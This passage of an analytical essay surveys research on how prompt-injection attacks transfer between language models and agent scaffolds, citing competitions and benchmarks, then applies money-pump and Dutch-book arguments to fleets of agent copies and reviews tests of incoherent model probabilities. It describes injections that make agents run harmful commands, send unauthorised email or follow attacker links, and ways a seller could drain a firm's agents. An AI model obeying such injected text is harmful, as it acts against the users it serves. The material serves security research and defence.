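| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 25–64% on the more vulnerable models | 0% |

An attack that had beaten Opus 4.5 had a good chance of working on any other model tested. By contrast, none of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1 percent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many attacks fail when rerun on the model they first beat, so a transfer rate should be compared with the success rate of those reruns, not with 100 percent. Attacks from Opus 4.5 worked as well, or nearly as well, on many of the other models as they did when rerun on Opus 4.5.

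All 2,679 attacks had a combined success rate of 53 percent on Qwen3 VL, 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5. The attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, nearly three times the rate for all attacks on that model.

The 2.5 percent success rate on Opus 4.5 comes to about 67 successes. At least 22 of these came from replaying the 44 attacks that had first succeeded against Opus 4.5, and at least 18 came from attacks on Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same developer. That leaves at most about 27 successes from the other 2,485 attacks, or 1.1 percent. Someone who collects injections that work on other companies' models will therefore have very few that work on Opus 4.5.

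Gray Swan (2025) gave less detailed figures for an earlier competition, counting 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in March and April 2025. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the company's competitions, Zou put the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15 to 50 percent. This range is of little use to an attacker unless he knows which model the attack transfers from and which it transfers to.

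### Why attacks on resistant models travel further

Dziemian and colleagues think attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models use simpler tricks. One participant's template supports the idea of a shared weakness. With small changes, it produced 63 successful attacks across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

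However, the asymmetry could arise without a common weakness. If attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance, an attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model will beat most others, whatever mechanism it uses. The tests of jailbreak suffixes showed the same asymmetry between two small models. Suffixes from the model that was harder to jailbreak worked better on the easier one than suffixes from the easier model did on the harder one.

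The scenarios may also explain part of the asymmetry. No attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 main scenarios, so the 44 attacks that did work on it come from the remaining scenarios, which may be easier to attack on every model. The attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL come from a wider range of scenarios, including some where none worked on Opus 4.5. A fairer test would compare attacks from both models within the same scenario.

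Another difficulty with the competition is that participants chose which models to attack. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running the same 630 attacks on each of six models. The benchmark, TRAP, pairs each of 18 ordinary tasks with each of 35 injections. The agents worked on copies of popular websites for email, shopping and similar tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to the attacker's site.

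Thirteen percent of the injections worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 and 43 percent worked on DeepSeek-R1. Those that worked on GPT-5 transferred to the other five models at an average rate of 82.5 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

Every model was tested on the same 630 injections. Of these, 80 worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 worked on both. So 89 percent (71/80) of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26 percent (71/273) transferred in the other direction. The rates differ because many more injections worked on DeepSeek-R1 than on GPT-5.

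The 71 injections that worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are evidence that the models share weaknesses. If their failures had been unrelated, 43 percent of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, or about 35, would have worked on DeepSeek-R1. Part of the excess arose because buttons worked much better than links on every model. Buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 191 of DeepSeek-R1's 273. If half the combinations used each form, this difference alone would raise the expected overlap to about 48. The remaining gap, from 48 to 71, is better evidence that the same texts and situations mislead both models, though some websites or tasks may also be easier to attack than others.

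A low attack success rate also doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks well. Only 17 percent of the injections worked on Llama 4 Maverick, but it completed only 22 percent of the ordinary tasks without an attack. It may often have failed before reaching the point where an injection could work. Even so, the injections that did work on it transferred at an average rate of 70 percent.

Attacks written for weaker models sometimes work on stronger ones. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 839 participants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The assistant ran on one of two small models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers later replayed attacks on models that had not been in the competition, and the success rate was 58 percent on GPT-4o, 47 percent on GPT-5 mini and 23 percent on GPT-5 with a high level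 of reasoning. Attacks in the replay only had to trigger the unauthorised action, not hide it from the user, which is an easier goal than in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

### How the competition shaped its own results

The replay included only attacks that had already succeeded. An attack that failed on one model but would have worked on another was left out unless someone also tried it on the second. The collection is also uneven, with 344 attacks developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 on Opus 4.5. The success rate of the whole collection on a given model therefore mostly reflects how well that model resists attacks developed on vulnerable models.

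Participants could move between models and reuse a strategy that had worked, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the transfer rates. For example, a participant might find a text that works on three easy models, then adjust it until it also works on Opus 4.5. In the replay, this counts as an Opus 4.5 attack that transfers to the three easy models, although the participant chose the text because it worked on them. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, so a few people's habits could have affected the rates considerably.

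Other features of the competition also made attacking easier. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A seller who posts text on a product page doesn't know what the customer has asked for or which tools the agent has. The organisers also asked providers to switch off their separate filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35 percent of the time without reasoning and 30 percent with it, though this is only one comparison. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and an attacker who can continue the conversation might do better.

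TRAP gives a rough idea of how much it helps an attacker to know the user's task. For two tasks, the researchers changed at most a fifth of each injection to mention what the user wanted. The average success rate rose from 3.3 to 18.6 percent for a calendar task and from 6.7 to 16.7 percent for a food delivery task. The samples are small, and the researchers picked tasks on which the agents were especially vulnerable. Still, the results suggest that an attacker targeting a fleet of agents has to choose between text that works well for one kind of request and text that works less well for many kinds.

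### The same attack in a different scaffold

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the effect of a new scaffold by moving their email attacks to a simple coding agent running GPT-4o. The agent had new instructions, and the user asked it to analyse a data file that contained the emails. The attacks succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent in the original email assistant.

At most 64 percent of the successful attacks (37 of 58) survived the move to the coding agent, since some of the 37 may have worked only there. The coding agent also still had a tool for sending email. In a scaffold without one, an attack that aims to send an email can't succeed, however well it persuades the model.

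The researchers also had a language model rewrite the attacks for other goals. The rewritten attacks made an agent upload a file 28 percent of the time and delete a calendar entry 45 percent of the time. This is transfer of a method, because both the text and the goal had changed.

*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of coding assistants, separates the scaffold from the model more clearly. It simulated five commercial assistants from their leaked instructions and ran them all on Claude 4 Sonnet, so the agents were copies of one model with different scaffolds. The attacker tried to make the agent run a harmful command by placing text in the description of an extra tool, which an agent reads whatever the user asks.

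For one of the attacks, the researchers wrote text by hand, fitted it to each command and used it on all five assistants. It succeeded 78 percent of the time in the simulations of Copilot and Trae, 38 percent for Cursor, 35 percent for Cline and 20 percent for Windsurf. The model was the same each time, so the scaffold alone could change the success rate almost fourfold.

The researchers' own method searched for a separate text for each scaffold and did much better, averaging 87 percent success. They then kept those texts and replaced the model. The table gives the success rates in percent.

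| Simulated assistant | Claude 4 Sonnet (source) | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 92 | 61 | 52 | 21 |
| Copilot | 85 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 95 | 95 | 14 | 23 |
| Trae | 89 | 29 | 24 | 2 |
| Windsurf | 73 | 15 | 13 | 34 |

Switching from Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5 did not reduce the attack's success in Cline's scaffold, but reduced it to zero in Copilot's. The transfer rate between these two models therefore depends on the scaffold, even for attacks produced by one method. Xie and colleagues suggest that Copilot's scaffold ran all its tool descriptions together in one unbroken line, so the search found text that depended on how Claude 4 Sonnet read that line.

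Knowing the scaffold's instructions also made a large difference. When the search used only two sample requests, it averaged 70 percent with the full instructions and 20 percent without them. It reached 71 percent with publicly available instructions that were related but not identical, so an attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the target's scaffold.

On the real products, the tailored texts succeeded about 50 percent of the time, while the handwritten attack fell from an average of 50 percent in simulation to 2 percent. The researchers think the tailored texts did worse than in simulation because of the products' defences and differences between the simulations and the real assistants. Tests on a similar-looking scaffold may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a fixed string will work on a real product.

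Filters in the scaffold can stop attacks that work on the model. In the main phase of the email competition, about 24,400 submissions made the model send exactly the message the attacker wanted, but detectors flagged about 21,400 of them, or 88 percent. In a later phase, no attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded when the organisers combined all the defences. Anthropic found a similar effect when it tested its browser agent with an automated attacker. With the same Opus 4.5 weights throughout, the attack success rate was 8.0 percent for the model alone, 7.6 percent with older safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones.

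### Newer attacks and newer models

Gray Swan has continued to hold competitions and update its benchmark. The version that Anthropic used in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from the first half of the year. Gray Swan selected the attacks because they transferred well. Against Claude Fable 5.1, single attempts succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. Among other companies' models, the lowest success rate for 15 attempts was 9.2 percent, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24 and 53 percent.

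Most of the remaining successes against Fable 5.1 came when it was operating a computer through its screen. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1 percent for screen use, 0.3 percent for coding and zero for tool use. A fleet of Fable 5.1 agents that mostly operates screens would therefore be at more risk than one that mostly writes code.

A low attack success rate may soon be out of date. In July 2026, Schneier on Security quoted a rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8 percent, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to those it reports. The testing setup had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

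Anthropic also notes that models used in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants often tailored their attacks to them. It therefore reports results only for models that participants had not targeted. If tailoring matters this much, even attacks selected for transferring well must work partly for reasons specific to one model.

Copies of the same agent may not always run on the same model. In the September tests, a classifier passed some of Fable 5.1's work to an older model, Opus 4.8, in 23 percent of all runs and about half of the coding runs. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. These rates are almost equal, but with so few successes, a real difference could easily go undetected. Someone attacking many copies of what appears to be one model may therefore need a text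 that works on two.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the attacks. In the July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the most resistant of three related models, with an attack success rate of 20.0 percent in 15 attempts, followed by Terra at 30.4 percent and Luna at 43.9 percent. OpenAI's own tests of indirect injections gave the opposite order, with average success rates of 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

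Opus 5 did better still in its own software, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 2 percent, which could mean 200 hijacked agents among 10,000 copies.

Attackers can also use newer models to write new injections. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a list of techniques drawn from their competition and had it write 500 attacks, with no feedback from the targets. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. The success rate on GPT-5.2 was only 2 percent, but an attacker needs just one attack that works reliably.

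## Why a money pump depends on what each copy remembers

Each injection in the competitions needed to succeed only once, in one conversation. A money pump needs several trades, so its success depends on what the agent knows about the other trades when it makes each one. Philosophers have worked out defences for a single agent, but most rely on memory or foresight that separate copies of a model don't share.

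### The pump

Suppose an agent prefers kettle B to kettle A, C to B, and A to C. These preferences are cyclic, and a sensible-looking rule can produce them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) mentions a chooser who compares options on three criteria and prefers whichever wins on at least two. Here are three kettles ranked from 1 (best) to 3 on each criterion.

| Kettle | Speed | Quietness | Lightness |
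|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

B beats A on speed and quietness, C beats B on speed and lightness, and A beats C on quietness and lightness.

The agent prefers kettle B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $1 to swap a kettle for one it prefers. It starts with A. A seller offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, charging $1 each time. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with A again, $3 poorer. The fees must be small enough that the agent still wants each swap. For example, it must prefer having A and being $3 poorer to having C and being $2 poorer.

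### Escapes for an agent with a memory

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. He assumes that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone better informed needn't be a sign of irrationality.

An agent with this knowledge can reason backwards. It would accept the third offer, since it prefers A to C. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A and $3 poorer, while refusing would leave it with B and $1 poorer. It prefers B, so it would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, it accepts the first offer and stops, having paid $1 for a kettle it likes better.

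Rabinowicz's *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014) shows that a persistent seller can defeat this kind of foresight. The seller visits exactly three times and repeats any offer the agent has refused. On the last visit, the agent will accept whatever swap the seller offers. An agent holding B on the second visit will therefore end up with A after three fees if it accepts, or C after two if it refuses. It prefers the first outcome, so it accepts. If it had refused on the first visit, similar reasoning would have led it to C after two fees. Its choice on the first visit is therefore also between A after three fees and C after two, and it accepts that offer too.

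Gustafsson thinks this version assumes too much, because the agent has to trust that it will choose rationally later even after it has chosen irrationally. In the pump he prefers, the seller makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one. The offers, in order, are to keep A for $1, to swap A for C free, and to swap A for B free. The agent would accept the last offer, since it prefers B to A. At the second offer it would therefore be choosing between C and B, and would take C. At the first it is choosing between C and A minus $1. It prefers A minus $1, so it pays $1 for a kettle it already had.

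Another way to escape the pump is to decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan. Gustafsson rejects six versions of this. He argues that an agent acts irrationally if it sticks to the plan while preferring to deviate. An agent that changes its preferences to fit the plan avoids the pump, but only by giving up the preferences the argument was meant to discredit. An agent could also make itself unable to deviate, but the original problem doesn't include that option. He also thinks it irrational to refuse a trade merely to avoid being pumped, because by the time the last offer comes, the agent has already lost the chance to keep A for free.

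A money pump fails if the owner's software blocks paid swaps, so an owner who only wants to protect his money doesn't need to decide whether the agent is rational.

A more flexible escape is to refuse any option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A for B, it must refuse C, which it likes less than A. It stops with B after one fee, even though it prefers C to B.

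This rule works better for an agent whose preferences have gaps instead of cycles. Such an agent prefers neither A nor B, even when one of them is $1 cheaper. Without the rule, it might swap A for B and then pay $1 to swap back. The rule makes it refuse the second swap, and refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A minus $1 to B.

The rule also bears on a well-known argument that advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility because theorems show that any other agent is exploitable. The theorem most often cited, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. The theorem contains nothing about exploitation. That part of the argument comes from money pumps, which require further assumptions, including that the agent won't follow a rule like this one.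 Gustafsson would reply that an agent has no reason to refuse one option because of another it can no longer have. He also constructs a longer pump in which an agent with gaps in its preferences pays at the start because it is cautious about its own later choices. But his reply is about what the agent has reason to do, and a designer can build in the rule anyway.

All these escapes use information about other choices. An agent with foresight has to know which offers are coming and how it will respond. An agent that follows the refusal rule has to remember what it turned down, and one that keeps to a plan has to remember the plan or find it in its instructions.

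### Three copies and one owner

Suppose a firm runs three copies of the agent in three offices, which hold kettles A, B and C respectively. The seller has a kettle B of his own. He swaps it for the first copy's A, then that A for the third copy's C, and then that C for the second copy's B. Each copy pays him $1.

| | Before | After | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | A | B | $1 |
| Second copy | B | C | $1 |
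| Third copy | C | A | $1 |
| The firm | A, B, C | A, B, C | $3 |

The seller has a B again and the firm has the same three kettles, but the firm has paid him $3. Each copy made only one swap and got a kettle it preferred, so none has seen a cycle. Foresight wouldn't have helped, because no copy had a later choice to predict, and the refusal rule wouldn't have applied, because no copy had turned anything down before.

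The seller also needs each copy's preference to last through only one fee, rather than the three he would charge a single agent. With 3,000 copies, he could collect $3,000 without charging any of them twice.

The example assumes that the copies have the same preferences in every context and don't share a ledger. If they recorded their trades in one place, a simple program could detect that the firm's stock was unchanged while its cash was falling.

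It also matters that the three copies work for the same customer. If they worked for three different customers, each customer would have paid $1 for a kettle their agent preferred to the old one. None would have paid to get back what they started with, so this would look like ordinary trade. To pump separate customers, the seller would have to take each customer's agent through the whole cycle of swaps, and an agent that remembered the earlier swaps could then use the escapes.

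The example also fails Gustafsson's test for showing that the preferences are irrational, because the seller knows the whole scheme and the copies don't. Gustafsson argues that one agent at different times should be able to coordinate because its preferences stay the same and it knows what it chose earlier. The three copies share preferences but don't know what was chosen earlier. They may therefore not be irrational, but the firm still loses $3.

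### Deciding one by one

Rabinowicz argues that this kind of exploitation depends on how an agent makes decisions as well as on its preferences. An agent that is competent at logic and mathematics and wants to be better off can be exploited through a set of trades or bets only if it decides on them one by one. If it considered all three swaps together, it would see that refusing them leaves it with the same kettle and $3 more than accepting them all would. Even with cyclic preferences, it might be able to choose reasonably from the whole set.

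Rabinowicz finds money pumps and Dutch books more convincing when the offers come at different times. People often decide one by one because they can't settle all their future choices in advance, but someone who receives several offers together would need what he calls "artificial blinkers" to consider each while ignoring the rest. With separate copies, the seller can approach all three in the same second, and each will still consider its offer alone because it doesn't know about the others.

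The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that an agent that decides on each offer separately never chooses an option that is worse than another available to it. It can never choose to refuse all the offers, present and future, so its losses are more like a tax on its preferences than a sign of irrationality. Rabinowicz replied that the agent might be able to decide on the whole series at the start but not do so. Levi answered that ignoring available options is itself irrational, which Rabinowicz considers too demanding because nobody considers every option. Levi's first point seems right for the three copies, because none of them could refuse on behalf of the others, and only the firm could refuse for all three.

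Game theorists have described positions like the firm's. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) treats one program that users deploy in several contexts as a single agent that forgets. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) mentions copies that don't know what another copy just knew, and *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that a team facing an adversary can be treated as one forgetful player.

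A forgetful player can still follow a rule fixed in advance. The firm could tell every copy to refuse all paid swaps, or only to refuse to give up C for A, which is enough to break the cycle. Each copy can apply either rule without knowing what the others have done, though the firm may miss some swaps it would have wanted.

A forgetful player sometimes does best by choosing at random, which a single player with perfect memory never needs to do. Suppose the firm wants exactly one of three copies to accept an offer, but the copies can't tell which one they are. Under a fixed rule, either all three accept or none do. If each independently accepts with probability one third, exactly one accepts 44 percent of the time.

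### Must a language model have such preferences?

The three-copy pump works only if the model's preferences are cyclic. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models must have such preferences when someone questions them in separate contexts. A model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and he supposes that these reflect uncertainty about how to rank the options. With the letters changed to match the kettles, his example is:

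| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, C, B | 40% |
| C, B, A | 20% |
| B, A, C | 20% |
| B, C, A | 20% |

B is above A in the last three rankings, which have a total probability of 60 percent. The probability that C is above B is also 60 percent, as is the probability that A is above C. If the scaffold always takes the most probable answer, the agent picks B over A, C over B and A over C. These choices form a cycle, even though every ranking in the table is consistent. The same paradox can arise in majority voting, with rankings in place of voters.

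Goldstein makes a similar argument about bets. Suppose events X and Y can't both happen, and the model is unsure which of three sets of probabilities is right.

| Model's confidence in the set | X | Y | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

When asked about each in a separate context, the model gives its most probable answers: 30 percent for X, 40 percent for Y and 30 percent for "X or Y". At those prices, it will spend $70 on two bets, one that pays $100 if X happens and one that pays $100 if Y happens. It will also sell a bet that pays $100 on "X or Y" for $30. If either event happens, the model wins $100 and owes $100. If neither happens, no bet pays out. This is a Dutch book, because the model loses $40 in every case.

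Goldstein traces both problems to the difference between choosing the most likely answer and calculating the value of an action. A person with the same doubts about X and Y could average the three sets, weighted by confidence, and get 21, 25 and 46 percent. These add up correctly and don't allow a Dutch book.

A scaffold could do much the same by asking the model many times and averaging its answers. Under Goldstein's assumptions, this would nearly remove the Dutch book. But the money pump would remain if the scaffold settled each choice of kettle by majority vote. With 101 answers per choice, a kettle that the model picks 60 percent of the time would win the vote about 98 percent of the time, so the cycle would become very reliable.

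Most scaffolds draw a single answer at random. Goldstein says this makes models more vulnerable, because a model can be pumped as soon as it gives some probability to two different rankings. But random draws also make it less certain that a copy will accept each swap. In the kettle example, three copies would all accept their swaps only 22 percent of the time.

### Testing the assumptions

Goldstein's conclusion that cycles are guaranteed is too strong if the scaffold takes the most probable answer. If a single ranking has a probability above 50 percent, that ranking decides every comparison and there is no cycle. Without such a ranking, only some distributions produce cycles. He acknowledges that a cycle requires the model to spread its probability over enough rankings, and that it's hard to know how common such cases are.

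Goldstein considers the response that a model might be practically certain of its choices. He replies that its training on varied text rewards intermediate probabilities and penalises extreme ones. This is less convincing for models that developers have trained further by rewarding good answers, which can push the probability of one answer close to 100 percent. Goldstein mentions such training but treats it as irrelevant. An agent told to buy the cheaper of two identical kettles will presumably do so almost every time. Where the choice is less clear, he may be right that the model's probabilities are spread across the options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that no single ranking with random noise explains the choices of the models it tested.

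Goldstein also assumes that a model's probabilities match the meaning of the questions. If it thinks a statement is 40 percent likely to be true, it should think the opposite statement is 60 percent likely. A model could escape the pump by giving up this consistency. It might settle A against B and B against C first, then answer the question about A and C to fit. Goldstein objects that this would make the model worse at predicting text, so training would tend to discourage it. If a developer did build such a model, every copy would be protected without shared memory, because the defence would be in the weights.

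Alternatively, the model may have consistent beliefs and desires that its answers fail to express. Goldstein accepts this possibility but argues that a seller could still exploit the answers, which are all that matter to the seller.

The objection most relevant to copies is that, in one continuous conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and make the next one fit them. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, whose choices come from many separate contexts, from the agent of the context, which exists within one conversation. His argument applies to the first, while the second could in principle be fully consistent. A copy that has already chosen B over A and C over B can see that choosing A over C would complete a cycle, but it can't see this if two other copies made the earlier choices.

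### Two opposed predictions

Fleets are probably easier to pump than a single agent with a long memory. Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from rogue AI systems, and that short conversations might be safer because they leave preferences less stable. But the same instability exposes an honest firm to money pumps if it opens a new conversation for every purchase.

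The opposite prediction is that a pump built on one copy will often fail on the next, because preferences shift with context. Goldstein expects one model to produce different agents in different conversations, depending on how it answers the first questions. A seller may find a cycle on his own copy, only for a customer's copy to prefer A to B and refuse the first swap. If each of the cycle's three preferences has an independent 90 percent chance of holding in a new context, all three hold 73 percent of the time. If the chance is 60 percent, that falls to 22 percent.

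The seller may still profit from a stalled pump, since he keeps any fees he has collected. If each preference holds 60 percent of the time and the first refusal ends the pump, he would collect about $1.18 on average from the three copies, compared with $3 if the preferences never changed.

Random variation can even help him. If a fresh copy prefers B to A 60 percent of the time and A to B otherwise, he can sell the swap from A to B and later sell the swap back, without needing a third kettle. He repeats each offer in a new conversation until a copy accepts, and collecting both fees takes about four offers on average. But if the preference depends on something stable, such as the owner's instructions, a copy that refuses once will keep refusing.

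## Tests of incoherent probabilities and preferences

Goldstein explains how a language model's separate answers could contradict each other, but not how much they do in practice. Probabilities are easier to check than preferences, because the logical relations between events limit which probabilities are consistent. A tester can ask a model about several related events, treat the answers as prices for bets, and calculate how much a bettor could win whatever happens.

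### Betting against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran this test on 15 models using stock returns. They drew 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) from late 2025. For each, they showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, such as "below zero" or "between −1 and 1". They asked about each event in a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

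They then searched for the set of bets with the highest guaranteed profit, which is

max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is positive if the bettor buys a contract that pays out when the event happens, and negative if he sells one. The bettor chooses the bets that maximize his profit in the outcome that is worst for him, with the total stake limited to one unit. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, solves this problem exactly. The maximum is zero if and only if the model's probabilities are consistent.

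In one case, the model gave these probabilities:

| Next day's return, in standard deviations | Probability | Bettor's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buys 1/3 of a contract |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buys 1/3 of a contract |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sells 1/3 of a contract |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.2611 for the two contracts he buys and receives 0.2722 for the one he sells, so he gains 0.0111. If the return falls between −1 and 1, he collects 1/3 on one of his purchases and owes 1/3 on his sale. Otherwise no contract pays. Either way, he keeps the 0.0111, which is 1.11 percent of his stake. This figure also measures how inconsistent the answers are, since moving each probability by 0.0111 is just enough to make them add up.

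The average profit ranged from 0.2 percent of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 19.9 percent for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy. The least accurate model had an average squared error about 10 percent higher than the most accurate one. More accurate models also tended to be more consistent.

These profits are hypothetical, because nobody can trade with the models at these prices. An agent that accepted bets would probably charge a margin. If it charged one cent per dollar staked, a bettor could still make a sure profit from GPT-OSS-120B on at most six of the 100 stock-days, because the profit reached 1 percent on only six. The same margin on Mistral Small 3.2 would still leave an average profit of about 19 percent.

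### Reusing the bets

Andrews and Sarkar put the 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five passes. Another copy with the same context would therefore usually give the same prices. If 5 percent of questions get varying answers, at most 15 percent of randomly chosen sets of three questions contain such a question. But the bettor doesn't choose sets at random, and the answers that conflict most could also be the least stable.

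This stability also makes it less effective to ask the model many times and average its answers, a defence that would work under Goldstein's assumptions. Averaging five answers reduced the profit only modestly, because the answers had little random variation.

The researchers computed new bets from each model's own answers and never tried one model's bets on another, so the study doesn't show whether bets that profit against one model would also profit against another. Suppose a second model gave the three events in the table probabilities of 0.42, 0.41 and 0.80. The first two now add up to more than the third, so the same bets would lose the bettor 1 percent of his stake, and he would have to reverse them to profit. The procedure for computing bets carries over well, since it found a profit on all 15 models, but the models may have made quite different errors.

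The procedure takes 14 queries per stock-day for each model, or 1,400 queries for one pass through all 100 stock-days. The researchers made one pass on each of the 14 models other than GPT-OSS-120B. Including all the variations they tried on GPT-OSS-120B, the study took 365,100 queries. A bettor facing a fleet of identical copies could put the 14 questions to his own copy and offer the others only the resulting bets. He would have to ask the questions again for a different model.

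### Separate sessions and stray remarks

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one query, the inconsistency almost vanished, and what remained was about the size of rounding error. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced the inconsistency, but pairing events with weaker logical connections increased it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same effect with forecasting questions about politics, economics and technology. They tested three models on 30 scenarios each. When they asked related questions in separate chats, more than half the answers broke the rules of probability for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no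 lasting set of beliefs across separate chats.

In one pair of chats, Gemini gave a 35 percent probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88 percent probability that it wouldn't. The two probabilities add up to 123 percent. A bettor who sold the model half a contract on each would receive 0.615 and owe 0.5, for a sure profit of 11.5 percent of the stake.

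Ten thousand copies serving different customers are in effect ten thousand separate chats. The copies' owners can't ask all the related questions in one session, because the questions come from different people.

A bettor can gain more from a model's separate answers when the questions are more closely related. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding questions that each covered two stocks more than doubled the guaranteed profit, raising it by 0.24 percent of the stake from the original 0.21 percent. Adding questions can never lower the maximum profit, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size, and the more closely related sets still gave higher profits.

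The rate of incoherent answers also depends on which relation between probabilities is tested. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether five models gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. In English, no model did so in more than 10 percent of cases, and three never did. On English questions where the probability should only rise or only fall as some factor increases, each model got the direction wrong in 28 to 33 percent of cases. Three of the five models also answered in nine other languages, where this rate ranged from 26 to 47 percent. Such a reversal gives a bettor a sure profit only if one event includes the other. The similar error rates don't show that the models failed on the same questions.

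Irrelevant remarks could raise the profit from exploiting GPT-OSS-120B about tenfold, from 0.2 percent to roughly 2 percent. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven such remarks, and most made the answers significantly less consistent. The effect was largest when the person asking offered an uninformed guess at the probability or expressed optimism, but even mentioning a cup of coffee had some effect. Adding a news headline about the company, which is useful information, also greatly increased the inconsistency. Agents in ordinary use read many such remarks and headlines, so the 0.2 percent figure may be too low for them.

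In these experiments, the same remark accompanied all 14 questions. Copies in a fleet would have different remarks in their contexts. This could make each copy's answers harder to predict, but it could also create price differences between copies. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that ordinary training produces such differences. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from people who assert a claim, and half from people who deny it and write in a somewhat different style. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when a question's style resembles the first group's. If the answers are 60 percent in one style and 40 percent in the other, a bettor can buy a $1 contract on the claim for 40 cents and sell another for 60, gaining 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

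Dragonevskiy tested small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using bets that exploited inconsistencies between a model's answers to the same question in different formats, or to a claim and its negation. These bets guaranteed a profit of up to 15 percent of the stake. He argues that more data or a larger model wouldn't fix this, because training never compares the two answers. He then trained a model against a simulated bettor, which cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold. In half of the first runs, the model defeated the bettor by giving uninformative answers, so he added a reward for well-calibrated probabilities.

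### How often preferences form a cycle

Testers look for cyclic preferences by asking a model to choose one option from every pair in a set. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Some of the gambles came from a 1969 experiment on people and ranged in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. A chooser who picks the bigger prize when the chances are nearly equal, but the better chance when the gap is wide, will prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first.

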